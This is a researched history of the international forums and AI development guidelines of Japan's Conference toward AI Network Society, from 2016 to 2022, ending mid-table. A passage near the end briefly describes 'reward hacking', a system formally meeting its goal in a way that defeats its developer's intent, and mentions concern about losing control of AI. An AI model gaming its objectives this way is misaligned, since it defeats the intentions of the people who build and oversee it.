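# The international forums of Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society

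## What was the Conference toward AI Network Society, and why did it want an international forum?

The Conference toward AI Network Society ("the Conference") was an advisory group of academics, company executives and consumer representatives. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) set it up in October 2016 to draft guidelines for AI developers, in the hope that other countries would share them. A second set followed, for people who use AI or provide services with it. In March 2017 MIC held a two-day international symposium ("the 2017 forum") on the developer guidelines at the University of Tokyo. MIC's main targets were the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose privacy guidelines date from 1980.

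Most of the public record of these events consists of MIC's own slides, minutes, membership lists and press releases. Newspaper reports and G7 texts confirm parts of it, but they support a more modest account of what the G7 agreed to in 2016 than MIC usually gave.

### The ministry's advisory group

The Conference grew out of a smaller panel. From February to June 2016, MIC's research arm, the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, ran a study group of 37 scholars and other specialists to look ahead to the 2040s, according to *事務局説明資料*, the MIC staff's briefing papers for the Conference's first meeting. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired that group and then the Conference. MIC's draft founding terms, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）*, formally make the Conference a meeting of the institute's director and give the secretarial work to institute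 staff, so the ministry ran the process even though the members came from outside it.

Two subcommittees did the detailed work. Susumu Hirano, a law and policy scholar at Chuo University, led the subcommittee on development principles. It lasted a year, until October 2017, when the developer guidelines had been drafted and the Conference replaced it with a subcommittee on preparing the conditions for AI. Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo led the subcommittee on impact and risk assessment, which wrote scenarios of AI use in fields such as health, transport and manufacturing and considered what could go well or badly in each.

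By June 2017 the Conference had 34 members and four advisers, according to the list in its *報告書2017（案）* (2017), an overview of its draft report. University academics held most of the seats. The others included the presidents of NTT Data and Hitachi, the chairmen of NEC and Fujitsu, and executives from the Japanese arms of Microsoft and IBM. Google joined later than the founding members, when MIC added Susan Pointer, the company's senior public policy director for Asia and the Pacific, in the revised terms, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（改）*. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, had people on the Conference and both subcommittees at the start, but none on any of them by June 2017. Consumers had far fewer representatives, chiefly the head of a group concerned with technology for older people and, on the subcommittees, an officer of an association of internet users.

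### AI networking, and why it seemed to need international rules

The Conference was named after its central idea, "AI networking", which meant AI systems connecting to the internet, to one another and to other kinds of system. In *開会の辞*, his opening address to the 2017 forum, Sudoh (2017) described four stages of AI networking: AI systems each working alone over a network, then several systems co-operating, then networks linked to the human body or brain, and finally people and AI networks coexisting in every part of life.

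The Conference hoped to reach a "Wisdom Network Society" (*chiren shakai* in Japanese). Junichi Hamada, a former president of the University of Tokyo and one of the four advisers, explained the term at the forum in *AI Networking & Wisdom Network Society* (Hamada, 2017). He defined wisdom as the human ability to use intelligence to design societies and solve their problems. In a Wisdom Network Society, people would pool that ability through AI networks while remaining in charge of the networks.

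It is a vague ideal, and little in the guidelines depends on its details. Much more depends on Sudoh's argument for treating the governance of AI networking as an international matter, which ran as follows:

1. When an AI system has no network connection, its benefits and risks do not, as a rule, spread at once beyond the place where it stands.
2. When a system is on a network, they can spread at once, and in particular they can cross national borders.
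3. They also grow, because AI systems act together with other systems and because of network effects (a network matters more as more people and machines join it).
4. AI networking is itself going ahead across borders.
5. Governments and others therefore have to discuss its governance as an international or global problem.

If this is right, no country can deal with the risks by national rules alone. The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Sudoh put as a possibility. He gave no example of a harm that had crossed a border in this way, although two risks he listed elsewhere in the talk, hacking of AI systems and crime using AI-assisted malware, plainly can. The step is weaker for a bad loan decision or a faulty care robot, since a national regulator can often reach the firm that supplies the service.

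Sudoh also worried that, even within one country, people could hardly take part in society without using AI networks once most goods and services required access to them. He concluded that society should protect users' interests as a matter of inclusion and make access affordable and safe for everyone.

### Why soft law

For international rules, the Conference chose soft law, meaning guidelines and shared good practice that carry no legal penalty. Sudoh argued that governance should protect inventive research and fair competition, and so should generally be non-regulatory and non-binding. A year later, the Conference wrote in its *報告書２０１８* (2018) that AI was in its infancy and that legislation at that stage might deter people from developing or using it.

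Members had already raised some of the difficulties at the first meeting, on 31 October 2016, according to the Conference's minutes (2016). Toshiya Jitsuzumi, an economist, argued that because nobody could foresee what was coming, the guidelines should set only basic principles and leave the details to later generations. Koichi Hori, an engineer who advised Hirano's subcommittee, wanted the guidelines to be enforced through the market. If buyers preferred AI systems that met the guidelines, developers would profit by following them and no penalty would be necessary.

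This is an attractive answer to the worry that nobody will obey non-binding rules, but two colleagues saw gaps in it. Takehiro Ohya, a legal scholar, agreed with Hori in general but warned that people's free choices can harm minorities and violate human rights, and that some rights should never be traded against other interests. Hitoshi Mitomo, the vice-chair, pointed out that suppliers of AI know far more about it than buyers do. Mitomo's objection seems more damaging, because buyers can't reward compliance they can't see. However, he did not conclude that Japan needed binding law, and he also thought it hard to control everything by rules and guidelines.

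Soft law also suited a ministry hoping for an international text within a few years. MIC's staff took the OECD's guidelines on privacy, information security and cryptography as their models. All three consist of principles with explanatory text, the format the Conference adopted. The staff also set out how long each had taken. The OECD adopted its privacy guidelines in September 1980, a little over two and a half years after setting up an expert group, and its cryptography guidelines in March 1997, about thirteen months after the United States proposed them.

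### The Takamatsu proposal

MIC had started on that route before the Conference existed. On 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the G7's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) in Takamatsu, their first meeting in about twenty years. Two weeks earlier, Sudoh's study group had published an interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), which contained eight draft principles for AI research and development. The same day, The Japan Times (2016), citing unnamed sources, reported that the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would propose eight principles to the G7 and call for talks involving bodies such as the OECD.

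She did. MIC handed the ministers a single page, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with a line of explanation for each principle:

1. Transparency: people can explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. User assistance: the system helps users and gives them suitable chances to choose.
3. Controllability: humans can control the system.
4. Security: the system is robust and dependable.
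5. Safety: it does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: it does not infringe their privacy.
7. Ethics: researchers and developers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake.

In MIC's usual account, Takaichi proposed that the G7 lead international discussions on AI, aimed at a non-binding framework, and the participating countries agreed. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, gave this account at a later international meeting in *Towards AI Network Society*. Documents from the time give weaker evidence of an agreement. In their joint declaration, the G7 ICT Ministers (2016) mentioned AI once, in a list of emerging technologies with 5G and robotics, and adopted no AI principles. MIC's own summary from the closing day, *Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information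 and Communications Technology* (2016), uses "agreed" for several other subjects but "Japan proposed" for AI.

Takaichi's remarks to the press fit the smaller claim. According to The Japan Times (2016), she told reporters after the first day that her call for further discussion had general support. In MIC's transcript of the closing press conference, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), she said that the G7 should lead the work on AI development principles together with the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The British, EU, Italian, American and German delegates spoke next, and none mentioned AI.

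Most likely, the other countries were content for Japan to pursue the talks, but nobody wrote this into the agreed text. Even so, G7 ministers later credited the Takamatsu meeting with starting the debate. But Japan had gained only permission to continue, and if it wanted common principles, it would have to bring people together itself.

### What the nine principles expect of developers

The Conference used the eight principles as its starting draft. At the first meeting, Hirano argued that future AI would consist of many entangled systems, and that the guidelines should therefore address whether these systems could connect and work together. By March 2017, the outline had a ninth principle, collaboration, which was listed first.

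The Conference defined AI broadly for this purpose, as software that changes its own outputs or programs by learning in the course of use, together with any robot or cloud service containing such software. "Developers" included firms that offer network services with AI systems of their own making. In the June 2017 overview the Conference set out what it expected of them:

- **Collaboration:** pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together, by following international standards, for example, and licensing essential patents fairly.
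- **Transparency:** pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. The Conference did not expect developers to disclose algorithms, source code or training data.
- **Controllability:** test beforehand whether the system stays under control, and consider supervision by humans or by other trustworthy AI systems.
- **Safety:** take care that the system does not harm life, body or property through the machinery it operates.
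- **Security:** test the system's security in advance and build protection in throughout development.
- **Privacy:** assess the risk to privacy in advance and design the system to limit it.
- **Ethics:** respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and try to prevent unfair discrimination arising from bias in the training data.
- **User assistance:** give users timely information, usable controls and opportunities to choose, with vulnerable people in mind.
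- **Accountability:** explain the system's technical characteristics to users and listen to those it affects.

These are light duties. In Tsuchiya's English version, developers "pay attention to" four of the nine matters and "take into consideration" three more. Ethics is the only matter on which they simply "respect" something. The Conference also qualified many of the practical measures with phrases such as "to the extent possible" given the technology. This was deliberate, since its stated philosophy included sparing developers an excessive burden. As a result, a firm could do rather little and still truthfully say it had followed the guidelines.

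### Why a forum, and why in March 2017

Takaichi told the Conference at its first meeting that she wanted to lead the international discussion of AI, working with the G7 and the OECD. In her 2017 New Year message (*年頭挨拶*, ITUジャーナル), she announced a March symposium in Tokyo on turning the principles into guidelines and spoke of Japan playing a central role. MIC later listed the forum among its *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*.

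Others were competing for that role. Sudoh's opening slides included a chart of recent work elsewhere: two White House reports from late 2016, an ethics initiative by the engineering association IEEE, the Asilomar AI Principles from the Future of Life Institute (an American non-profit), and the European Parliament's February 2017 recommendations on robotics. A draft discussed only in Japanese committees could easily have gone unnoticed among these. By inviting people from several of the same circles, MIC could hear their objections early and familiarize them with its text.

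For that to work the text had to be unfinished, and it was. The sequence ran like this:

| Date | Text | State |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Eight principles for developers | One-page handout at Takamatsu |
| By March 2017 | Nine-principle outline for developers | Under discussion at the 2017 forum |
| 28 July 2017 | Development guidelines | Full draft of the nine principles, with commentary |
| 17 July 2018 | Ten draft utilization principles | For users of AI and providers of data |
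| August 2019 | Utilization guidelines | Full guidelines |

MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) dates the "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" to July 2017. The speakers who came to Tokyo on 13 and 14 March, more than four months before the Conference published the full draft, had only the outline. The programme on the site of the newspaper group Nikkei (2017) listed a talk by Hirano entitled "Toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline".

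## Which forums were held, and who took part?

MIC held three forums on the "AI network society", in 2017, 2021 and 2022, and cancelled one planned for 2020. It also co-hosted a conference in Paris with the OECD. Of MIC's own forums, only the 2017 one had a draft by the Conference on its agenda.

| Date | Place | Organiser | Foreign speakers | Subject | Conference draft on the agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
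| 13–14 March 2017 | University of Tokyo | MIC | Fourteen, from governments, the OECD, companies, universities and civil society | Guidelines for developers; benefits, ethics and risks | Yes: development guidelines, in outline |
| 26–27 October 2017 | OECD, Paris | OECD and MIC | Not named in MIC's notice | AI policy | Not stated |
| 12 March 2020 (called off) | Tokyo | MIC | Eight planned | The data economy | No |
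| 1 March 2021 | Online | MIC | Robert Gordon, Arun Sundararajan, Andrew Wyckoff | Productivity, data, the pandemic, governance | No |
| 1 March 2022 | Online | MIC | Laura Veldkamp, Richard Baldwin, Francesca Rossi | Data, work, regulation | No |

Nikkei, a source outside MIC, published advance programmes for the 2017 and 2020 forums, but it was a supporter of both, so its pages are weak independent confirmation.

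### Two days at the University of Tokyo

MIC said the 2017 forum was meant to let people from government, industry, universities and the public in Japan, the United States and Europe exchange views, and so advance the G7 and OECD discussions. In one of its advance plans, it also said the results would go into the development guidelines.

Three public research bodies sponsored the event, according to MIC's programme: the Japan Science and Technology Agency, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), and the AI centre of the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office and Nikkei were supporters. Interpreters translated between Japanese and English throughout.

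Most of the foreign guests spoke on the first day. Sudoh and Hamada opened it, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft then gave a lecture by remote link and took questions from Hori for ten minutes. After lunch, Edward Felten, the OECD's representatives, Greg Corrado of Google, Jaan Tallinn, a European Parliament official and others gave talks of up to twenty minutes each. An adviser to an Italian minister had five minutes for a message on the G7's work.

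Hirano then had 25 minutes to present the guideline work. MIC seems at one point to have hoped to show more than an outline, because another advance plan listed him as presenting "ver. 1.0" of the draft guidelines. Sudoh had already shown the audience the nine principles that morning, on a slide that sorted them by purpose. Collaboration was meant to promote the benefits of AI networking, and six principles, from transparency to ethics, were meant to limit its risks. User assistance supplemented these seven, and accountability was developers' duty to all stakeholders. Sudoh also separated the governance of AI development from the governance of its use and called the two complementary, which left room for the later utilization guidelines.

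After a short break, Sudoh moderated an 85-minute panel on governance. Six of its nine panellists came from abroad: Felten, Corrado, Tallinn, the European Parliament official, the Italian adviser and Anne Carblanc of the OECD. The other three were Hori, Yasuhiko Taniwaki, who headed MIC's Global ICT Strategy Bureau, and George Shishido, the deputy head of Hirano's subcommittee. In his slides for the day, Shishido argued that global governance had to balance academic freedom, human dignity, innovation, privacy and economic cost. MIC did not list Hirano on the panel, although his talk was the last one before it. Takaichi gave the day's final address.

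Hirano's talk and the panel together took less than two hours of a two-day programme. Several guest lectures also dealt with governance, but participants had little time to debate the wording of individual principles.

A much larger share of the second day's speakers came from Japanese organisations. RIKEN, NICT and a third national institute described their AI research, Shiroyama reported on his subcommittee's assessment of impacts and risks, and Marco Gilli, rector of the Politecnico di Torino, gave a keynote on the benefits of AI. The rest of the day consisted of a round table and four panels, each with only one panellist from an organisation abroad.

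| Session | Moderator | Panellist from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI networking and human society | Hitoshi Mitomo (programme) or Toyoaki Nishida (MIC's later summary) | Marco Gilli |
| Wealth and happiness | Hideaki Shiroyama | Cyrus Hodes |
| Ethics | Takehiro Ohya | David Heiner, Microsoft |
| Increasing the benefits | George Shishido | Marc Duranton |
| Dealing with the risks | Koichi Hori | Georg Borges |

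The moderators' closing remarks in MIC's April 2017 summary were fairly general. Shiroyama expected the definition of happiness itself to change, and wanted people to build a picture of the future society from specific uses of AI. Ohya said the ethics panel had centred on what "humanity" is and what it would mean for it to change. Shishido thought that individuals, society and the rules that balance competing interests would all have to change for AI networking to bring its full benefits. After the risk panel, Hori wanted more precise discussion of individual fields and technologies.

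### The foreign speakers

MIC's April summary quotes thirteen of the fourteen foreign speakers, which is reasonable evidence that those thirteen took part. The programme was printed in advance, so it can't prove that anyone attended.

Won-ki Min, a deputy minister in South Korea's science and ICT ministry who also chaired the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, probably spoke, though the evidence is thin. MIC gave him ten minutes on the programme, but its summary doesn't quote him or list South Korea among the countries represented. The summary does quote Sudoh welcoming participants from "Asian countries", and Min was the only listed speaker from an Asian country other than Japan.

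Three others came from governments or a parliament. Robert Bray headed a unit in the secretariat of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Duranton worked for France's atomic energy commission and attended as an expert for the French economy and finance ministry. Benedetta Arese Lucini delivered the Italian message. MIC's Japanese documents list her as an adviser to the minister of economy and finance, but Nikkei's English text lists her as an adviser to the minister of economic development. The English text is more likely to be right, since the economic development ministry was responsible for Italian communications policy.

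Douglas Frantz, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, sent a video, and Carblanc, who headed its digital economy policy division, came in person. MIC could reach the OECD, the organisation it most wanted to persuade, through both of them and Min.

Corrado, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, was Google's only speaker. Microsoft had two speakers, Horvitz and Heiner, who was a deputy general counsel. Horvitz and Corrado also sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a body that large technology companies had founded the year before to study AI's effects.

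The remaining speakers came from universities and civil society. Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had recently been deputy chief technology officer at the White House. Borges was a law professor at Saarland University in Germany. Tallinn had co-founded Skype, the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge research centre on risks to humanity's survival. Hodes had co-founded the AI Initiative, a project of The Future Society at Harvard's Kennedy School.

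Most of what MIC quotes from these guests concerns governance, and they often supported soft law and further international talks. Gilli spoke more broadly, saying he expected networked AI to learn from many kinds of data and bring about a fourth industrial revolution. He wanted better connections, education and interdisciplinary research so that people of different cultures could share in it.

The guests correspond quite closely to the other AI efforts charted in Sudoh's opening slides. Felten's keynote had the same title as one of the White House reports, Bray's committee had drafted the European Parliament's robotics recommendations, and Tallinn had ties to the institute behind the Asilomar principles. The chart also included the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, whose ethics committee chair, Yutaka Matsuo, was on the ethics panel. Only IEEE had nobody listed as speaking for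 its initiative.

Italy's two places were probably deliberate too. Italy was hosting the G7 that year, and the ICT and industry ministers were due to meet in September in Turin, where Gilli's university is.

### Who was missing

No speaker came from China, whether from its government, companies or universities. This is unsurprising for a forum aimed at the G7 and OECD, since China belongs to neither, but it fits poorly with Sudoh's case for global governance.

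Of the G7 countries other than Japan, only Italy and France had a speaker with a current government role. Nobody represented the British or Canadian government. MIC's summary mentions government participants from the United States, the EU, Italy, Germany and France, but Felten had left office and Borges was an academic, so no serving American or German official took part unless some were in the audience.

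Some of this was outside MIC's control. It had expected officials from Malaysia, but the April summary doesn't list that country. It had also expected the European Parliament's director for citizens' rights and constitutional affairs, but Bray, a less senior official, eventually spoke instead.

A different conference, easily confused with this forum, took place in Tokyo a week earlier. On 6 and 7 March, the Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong research group, held a meeting at Waseda University with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and other partners. The first day was a public symposium for up to 400 people and the second was for about 40 invited specialists, according to Digital Asia Hub's *AI for Social Good* (2017). The programme in Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia AI for Social Good* (2017) shows that Hirano gave a keynote on the second day, so some foreign specialists had a chance to hear him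 before MIC's forum opened.

### Paris, and then a gap

MIC had planned from the start to hold an event abroad after the one in Tokyo. MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017), a January progress report on its call for comments, schedules a symposium in Japan and then a joint forum with the OECD. The joint forum, titled "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", took place in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017, three months after the Conference published the full development guidelines. MIC's *Holding International Conferences on AI (Jointly Organized by OECD and MIC)* (2017) gives the date and the partners but lists no speakers.

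MIC appears to have held no forum in 2018 or 2019. A chronology in its September 2023 presentation lists the March 2017 forum and no other up to August 2019. The Conference drafted and finished the utilization guidelines in those years, so they seem to have had no forum like that of 2017. The Conference did invite public comments on its draft 2018 report, which contained the ten draft principles, and published replies to the main comments in its final report. Officials also presented the work at meetings organized by others, including the WSIS Forum, a United Nations event on the information society, where Tsuchiya spoke in March 2018. Neither was a substitute for presenting a draft in person to invited foreign critics.

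After the 2018 report, and before planning another forum, MIC gave the Conference new terms of reference. It asked the Conference to finish the utilization guidelines and follow up on the international talks, but also to promote the use of AI in society and make policy proposals "mainly from an economic standpoint".

### The forum that the pandemic stopped

MIC's *International Forum on AI Economic Society (International Symposium)* (2020), which announces a one-day event in Tokyo on 12 March 2020, shows the new emphasis. The event's subject was the data economy, in which companies profit more from information than from physical assets. MIC described Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon as the symbol of this economy. It said this kind of innovation was raising productivity, but also concentrating wealth and altering the balance between companies and between nations.

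There were to be 400 free seats, with a lottery if more people applied, according to Nikkei's *International Forum on AI Economic Society* (2020). MIC's draft programme, *AI 経済社会フォーラム* (2020), named six lecturers from abroad:

- Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University
- Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University's business school
- Geir Engdahl, chief technology officer of the Norwegian software company Cognite
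- Peter Sondergaard, who ran his own consultancy
- Google's head of public affairs for Asia and the Pacific
- Maarten De Ridder, a doctoral student in economics at Cambridge

The EU's ambassador to Japan and Dirk Pilat, a deputy director at the OECD, were scheduled to join the panels. No one was scheduled to discuss a Conference draft.

The International Forum on AI Economic Society, planned for 12 March 2020, never took place. MIC postponed it on 2 March because of the coronavirus, as announced in *Postponement of International Forum on AI Economic Society (International Symposium)* (2020).

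### 2021: productivity and platforms

The online forum of 1 March 2021 repeated much of the 2020 programme. Gordon and Sundararajan spoke again, and several of the Japanese participants returned. MIC's *国際シンポジウム「AIネットワーク社会フォーラム」* (2021) summarises the sessions, which now also covered the use of AI against the pandemic and its effects.

Gordon argued that AI and robots would have only a limited effect on productivity. He said American growth had been 0.9% in 2010–20, less than a quarter of its 1940s rate, despite the spread of digital networks. Robots were not new, and made up under 0.6% of American investment in durable goods in 2018. On jobs, he pointed out that after the Excel spreadsheet arrived, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 2 million to 1 million, but the number of accountants and auditors rose from 500,000 to 1.7 million, and financial analysis and management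 employed another 2 million.

The example shows that a tool can destroy one kind of office work and create more of another, but it doesn't settle whether AI will do the same as the spreadsheet. Gordon thought it would because he considered AI's intelligence narrow and unable to carry over from one task to another. That premise looks much weaker since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Sundararajan was more concerned with power. Large platform companies had taken it on themselves to keep public order around the American presidential inauguration that January, which he regarded as an unprecedented transfer of social responsibility to private firms. He wanted those responsibilities and the rules for exercising them to be clear and public. He also warned that an algorithm trained on biased data will keep reproducing the bias until somebody corrects it.

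Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, described the organisation's efforts to help policy keep up with technology. Its online AI observatory already covered more than 600 policies in over 60 countries, and more than 200 experts were working on how to put its AI principles into practice. The OECD also planned to measure the value of data by looking at storage costs, sale prices, market valuations and how data is exchanged.

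The Japanese sessions show why MIC cared about the economics. In his dialogue with Gordon, Kazumasa Iwata of the Japan Center for Economic Research put the share of companies actively using AI at over 80% in China, 51% in the United States and 39% in Japan. One panel discussed why Japanese firms were slow to share data and whether individuals should control the data they generate. The day ended with a panel on governance, but it was mostly about how companies such as NTT Data and Sony were applying principles they had already adopted.

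### 2022: data, work and Europe's law

The last of the three forums, on 1 March 2022, was also online and lasted only an afternoon. According to MIC's *Global Forum on AI Network Society 2022* (2022), Laura Veldkamp, an economist at Columbia University, argued that a company's value increasingly depends on the data it holds, because AI can turn data into knowledge. To profit from their data, firms need the right mix of people who manage data, people with older technical skills and people who can use AI. She thought algorithms that help with invention would do more for growth than those that only make predictions, but that AI would take decades to spread through the economy. Iwata was more optimistic, as his centre had estimated that full use of AI and connected devices could raise Japan's projected growth from under 1% to 5%.

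Richard Baldwin, a trade economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, expected a less gradual change. He thought digital technology grows slowly at first and then extremely fast, both automating white-collar work and letting cheaper workers abroad do it remotely. Bookkeeping, accounting and some legal work would disappear relatively soon. Work that depends on ethics, creativity, curiosity or motivation would last longer, because data on these is hard to collect. He wanted governments to prepare by retraining workers and helping them move.

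Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, returned to the subject of rules. She argued that AI ethics had moved from raising awareness to writing principles, and then to putting them into practice. She described the EU's draft AI Act as regulating applications of AI, with duties that vary across four levels of risk, and noted that IBM's own principles resembled the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI. She said companies should do more than the law requires.

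Sudoh moderated the panel that followed, which included Hirano and discussed the EU's draft at length. Five years earlier, in 2017, the two men had presented a Japanese text for foreign participants to respond to. The role of foreign guests had also changed. They gave lectures in 2021 and 2022, but every panellist worked for a Japanese organisation or, in one case, for IBM's Japanese arm. Time zones may partly explain this. No foreign government official spoke at either event, and Wyckoff was the only speaker representing an international organisation.

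There seems to have been no later forum in the series. The closest equivalent was an AI session at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, which Japan hosted in Kyoto in October 2023. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida spoke there, according to MIC's *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023). However, this was a UN event and was not held to promote a draft by the Conference.

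## How did foreign speakers and outside commenters receive the drafts?

Foreign speakers at the 2017 forum were mostly friendly to the Conference's project, at least in the remarks MIC chose to publish. The written comments were more critical, and the documents link them to more changes to the text.

### The agreement MIC reported

In its April 2017 summary, MIC drew three main conclusions from the two days:

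1. People from many sectors should work towards consensus through open, global and continuing discussion.
2. AI networking should serve a human-centred society in which people share its benefits widely, and education is important for this.
3. Soft law is the right approach to governance, and developers should be accountable. Collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, privacy, security and fairness all matter.

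MIC called these the "main directions" of the discussion. Two months later, the Conference went further in the June draft of its 2017 report, writing that participants had broadly agreed on these points and that leading experts from Japan and abroad had widely supported the ideal of a Wisdom Network Society.

MIC organised the event and selected the quotations, usually a sentence or two from each speaker. It sorted them under its three headings and used several twice. The absence of sharp criticism is therefore weak evidence of how the speakers received the drafts.

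Even the quotations MIC selected support the three conclusions unevenly. Of the thirteen foreign speakers quoted, eight called for international discussion or wider dialogue, so that conclusion looks well supported. It was also the easiest to accept, because it committed nobody to any particular rule. Only two foreign speakers, Gilli and Arese Lucini, appear under the human-centred heading, and both talked about education. The only person quoted on the Wisdom Network idea is Hamada, one of the Conference's own advisers, so the quotations contain no evidence that foreign experts widely supported it, though they may have.

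Felten, Bray and Borges explicitly supported soft law. Arese Lucini warned against regulating so heavily that innovation suffers, and Carblanc asked for flexible guidelines. MIC doesn't quote the other eight on the choice between soft law and legislation.

Three weeks after the forum, on 5 April, a private-sector meeting took place within the Japan–US talks on the internet economy. The Conference reported that American participants there also strongly supported the human-centred approach, agreed that development guidelines were necessary, and stressed technical standards.

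### Disagreements about law, scope and the distant future

The three supporters of soft law wanted rather different things from it. Felten opposed introducing new regulation of AI research and development while the technology was in its infancy. He preferred that governments interpret and apply existing laws and also develop soft-law approaches. Borges was closer to MIC's position and argued that AI networking needed guidelines built around non-binding principles that countries shared. Because Felten relied largely on existing law, someone could accept his view and still see little need for nine new principles.

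Bray's support for soft law was limited to international co-operation on AI. His top priority was safety, meaning that AI must not harm humans, and he called for international standards on it. The European Parliament, meanwhile, was pressing for binding rules. A month before the forum, it had asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots, covering a dedicated EU agency, a register of smart robots and liability for damage, as the Conference noted in the July draft of its report. Countries can co-operate through soft law and still have binding laws at home, and nothing in Bray's remark suggests that Europe would give up binding law.

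Corrado argued that AI systems vary so much that it is unrealistic to apply one approach to all of them, and that people should combine several flexibly. But he accepted that developers should make clear what a system will do, how people should and shouldn't use it, and how it uses their data. MIC's staff had partly anticipated this difficulty with a common text. Their issues paper of 15 December 2016 proposed one set of guidelines for all fields, with further guidelines for particular fields if the people working in them wanted any.

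Carblanc asked for high-level principles and technology-neutral guidelines, which is close to what the Conference wrote. But she also wanted risks to be managed throughout a system's life. Guidelines for developers can't achieve this alone, because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after its developer hands it over. The Conference gave much the same reason for planning separate guidance for users.

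Speakers also differed on how far ahead to look. Tallinn urged people to take seriously the risk of losing control of AI, and wanted experts and citizens to hold international discussions on principles for AI research. The White House officials with whom Felten had worked were less worried about such risks. In their 2016 report, as the Conference summarised it, they accepted that general AI (AI able to handle as wide a range of tasks as people can) was at least decades away, and concluded that concern about superintelligence should not be the main driver of public policy.

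The Conference leaned towards Tallinn's view and defined AI broadly enough to include future general systems. Most members favoured this, but a minority objected that general AI was a distant prospect and that including it might needlessly restrict research. In defending the majority's choice, the Conference cited Carblanc, who had said at the forum that the guidelines should take account of future AI as well as the systems then in development. This is the clearest link between a foreign guest's remark and the text, but the Conference cited her as one of several supports, and its members had discussed general AI before she spoke. General-purpose AI models were in wide use within six years, so the majority's choice now looks like the better one.

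Tallinn's worry was also already in the draft. In December 2016 MIC's staff had discussed "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its goal in a way that defeats the developer's intention. The Conference mentioned this risk in a footnote on controllability in the July 2017 draft guidelines.

The guests' emphasis on fairness made less difference. Horvitz, Felten, Carblanc and Heiner all raised fairness, bias or discrimination, and MIC included fairness in its list of what mattered. But the July draft has no fairness principle and covers the subject only under ethics, in the clause on biased training data. Shigeo Kawashima, a member of the developer subcommittee, had suggested such a clause by email before the forum, and MIC's staff had put it in their December paper.

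Hori closed the panel on risks by saying that people seemed to share the broad direction, with little conflict at the abstract level, but that detailed work on each field and technology was still to come. That seems right, and it makes the agreement in Tokyo less impressive, because almost anyone can support safety, privacy and transparency in general. Disagreement starts when, for example, a hospital wants an explanation that its supplier regards as a trade secret. The Conference left field-specific questions, including whether to write guidelines at all, to the people working in each field. In December 2018 Hori co-chaired a session on accountability at a G7 meeting in Montreal, where, according to MIC's note, participants were still asking for a bridge between abstract principles and concrete measures.

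### Written objections

From 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, MIC invited comments on the main issues for the guidelines, so the Conference had them before the forum. The Conference said they came from industry, academia and the public. Its table of replies summarises the main comments by subject and has no column for commenters' names.

One objection was that, without a definition of AI, nobody could tell what the guidelines covered, which might deter people from developing software. The Conference had deliberately left the term undefined because researchers disagree about it. In response, it added a definition for use only in the guidelines.

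Another objection was that the guidelines might overburden people who write AI software for others to build into larger systems, since nobody can ensure control, security or safety for a piece of software in isolation. The proposed remedy was to focus the guidelines on those who develop whole systems or networks. The Conference replied that its principles applied at the level of the AI system, and set out what it expected of system developers.

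One identified commenter was the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association for internet and other newer companies. In its submission of 31 January 2017, JANE argued that innovation in AI needs a free and open environment. It asked MIC to clarify how AI differed from existing information systems, even if a clear definition was impossible. It thought privacy problems were better dealt with when people use AI than when developers build it, and it warned that promoting third-party certification and disclosure by developers could discourage development. It also wanted MIC to consider public acceptance of AI and the economic and social disparities that AI might cause.

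The warning about certification responded to a proposal that MIC's staff had made in their December paper. They suggested that governments consider a scheme in which developers would volunteer information and an outside body would certify that an AI met the principles. If the AI then harmed a third party, a user who had relied on the certificate might face less legal liability. The staff also suggested that governments take the principles into account when setting conditions for public procurement and research grants.

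These were the strongest incentives in the plan. Certification would also have partly addressed Mitomo's point that suppliers of AI know far more about it than buyers do. The staff intended the proposals for a companion document for governments, not for the guidelines. The July draft guidelines have an annex on what governments and others should do, but it mentions neither certification nor conditions on public money. JANE got the result it wanted on certification, although the Conference didn't credit its submission.

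On privacy, JANE was less successful, as the July draft kept privacy among the developers' duties.

Foreign companies could raise objections without sending written comments, because IBM, Microsoft and Google all had people on the developer subcommittee by June 2017, according to the Conference's membership list. Early on, Kazushi Kuse of IBM Japan told the subcommittee that transparency and control were hard to guarantee but that something had to be done. He wanted the guidelines to take account of how people used each AI and whether a human made the final decision.

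A second round of comments, on the draft report and guidelines, ran from 14 June to 7 July 2017. Commenters had a better chance of changing the nine principles in the January round, because after the second the Conference made only slight changes, such as adding explanations, and kept the principles' June wording.

### How the text changed

Between the eight principles of April 2016 and the draft of July 2017, the main changes were these:

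| Change | When it appeared | What the documents connect it with |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration added and placed first | By 15 December 2016 | Neither the forum nor written comments; members had proposed it |
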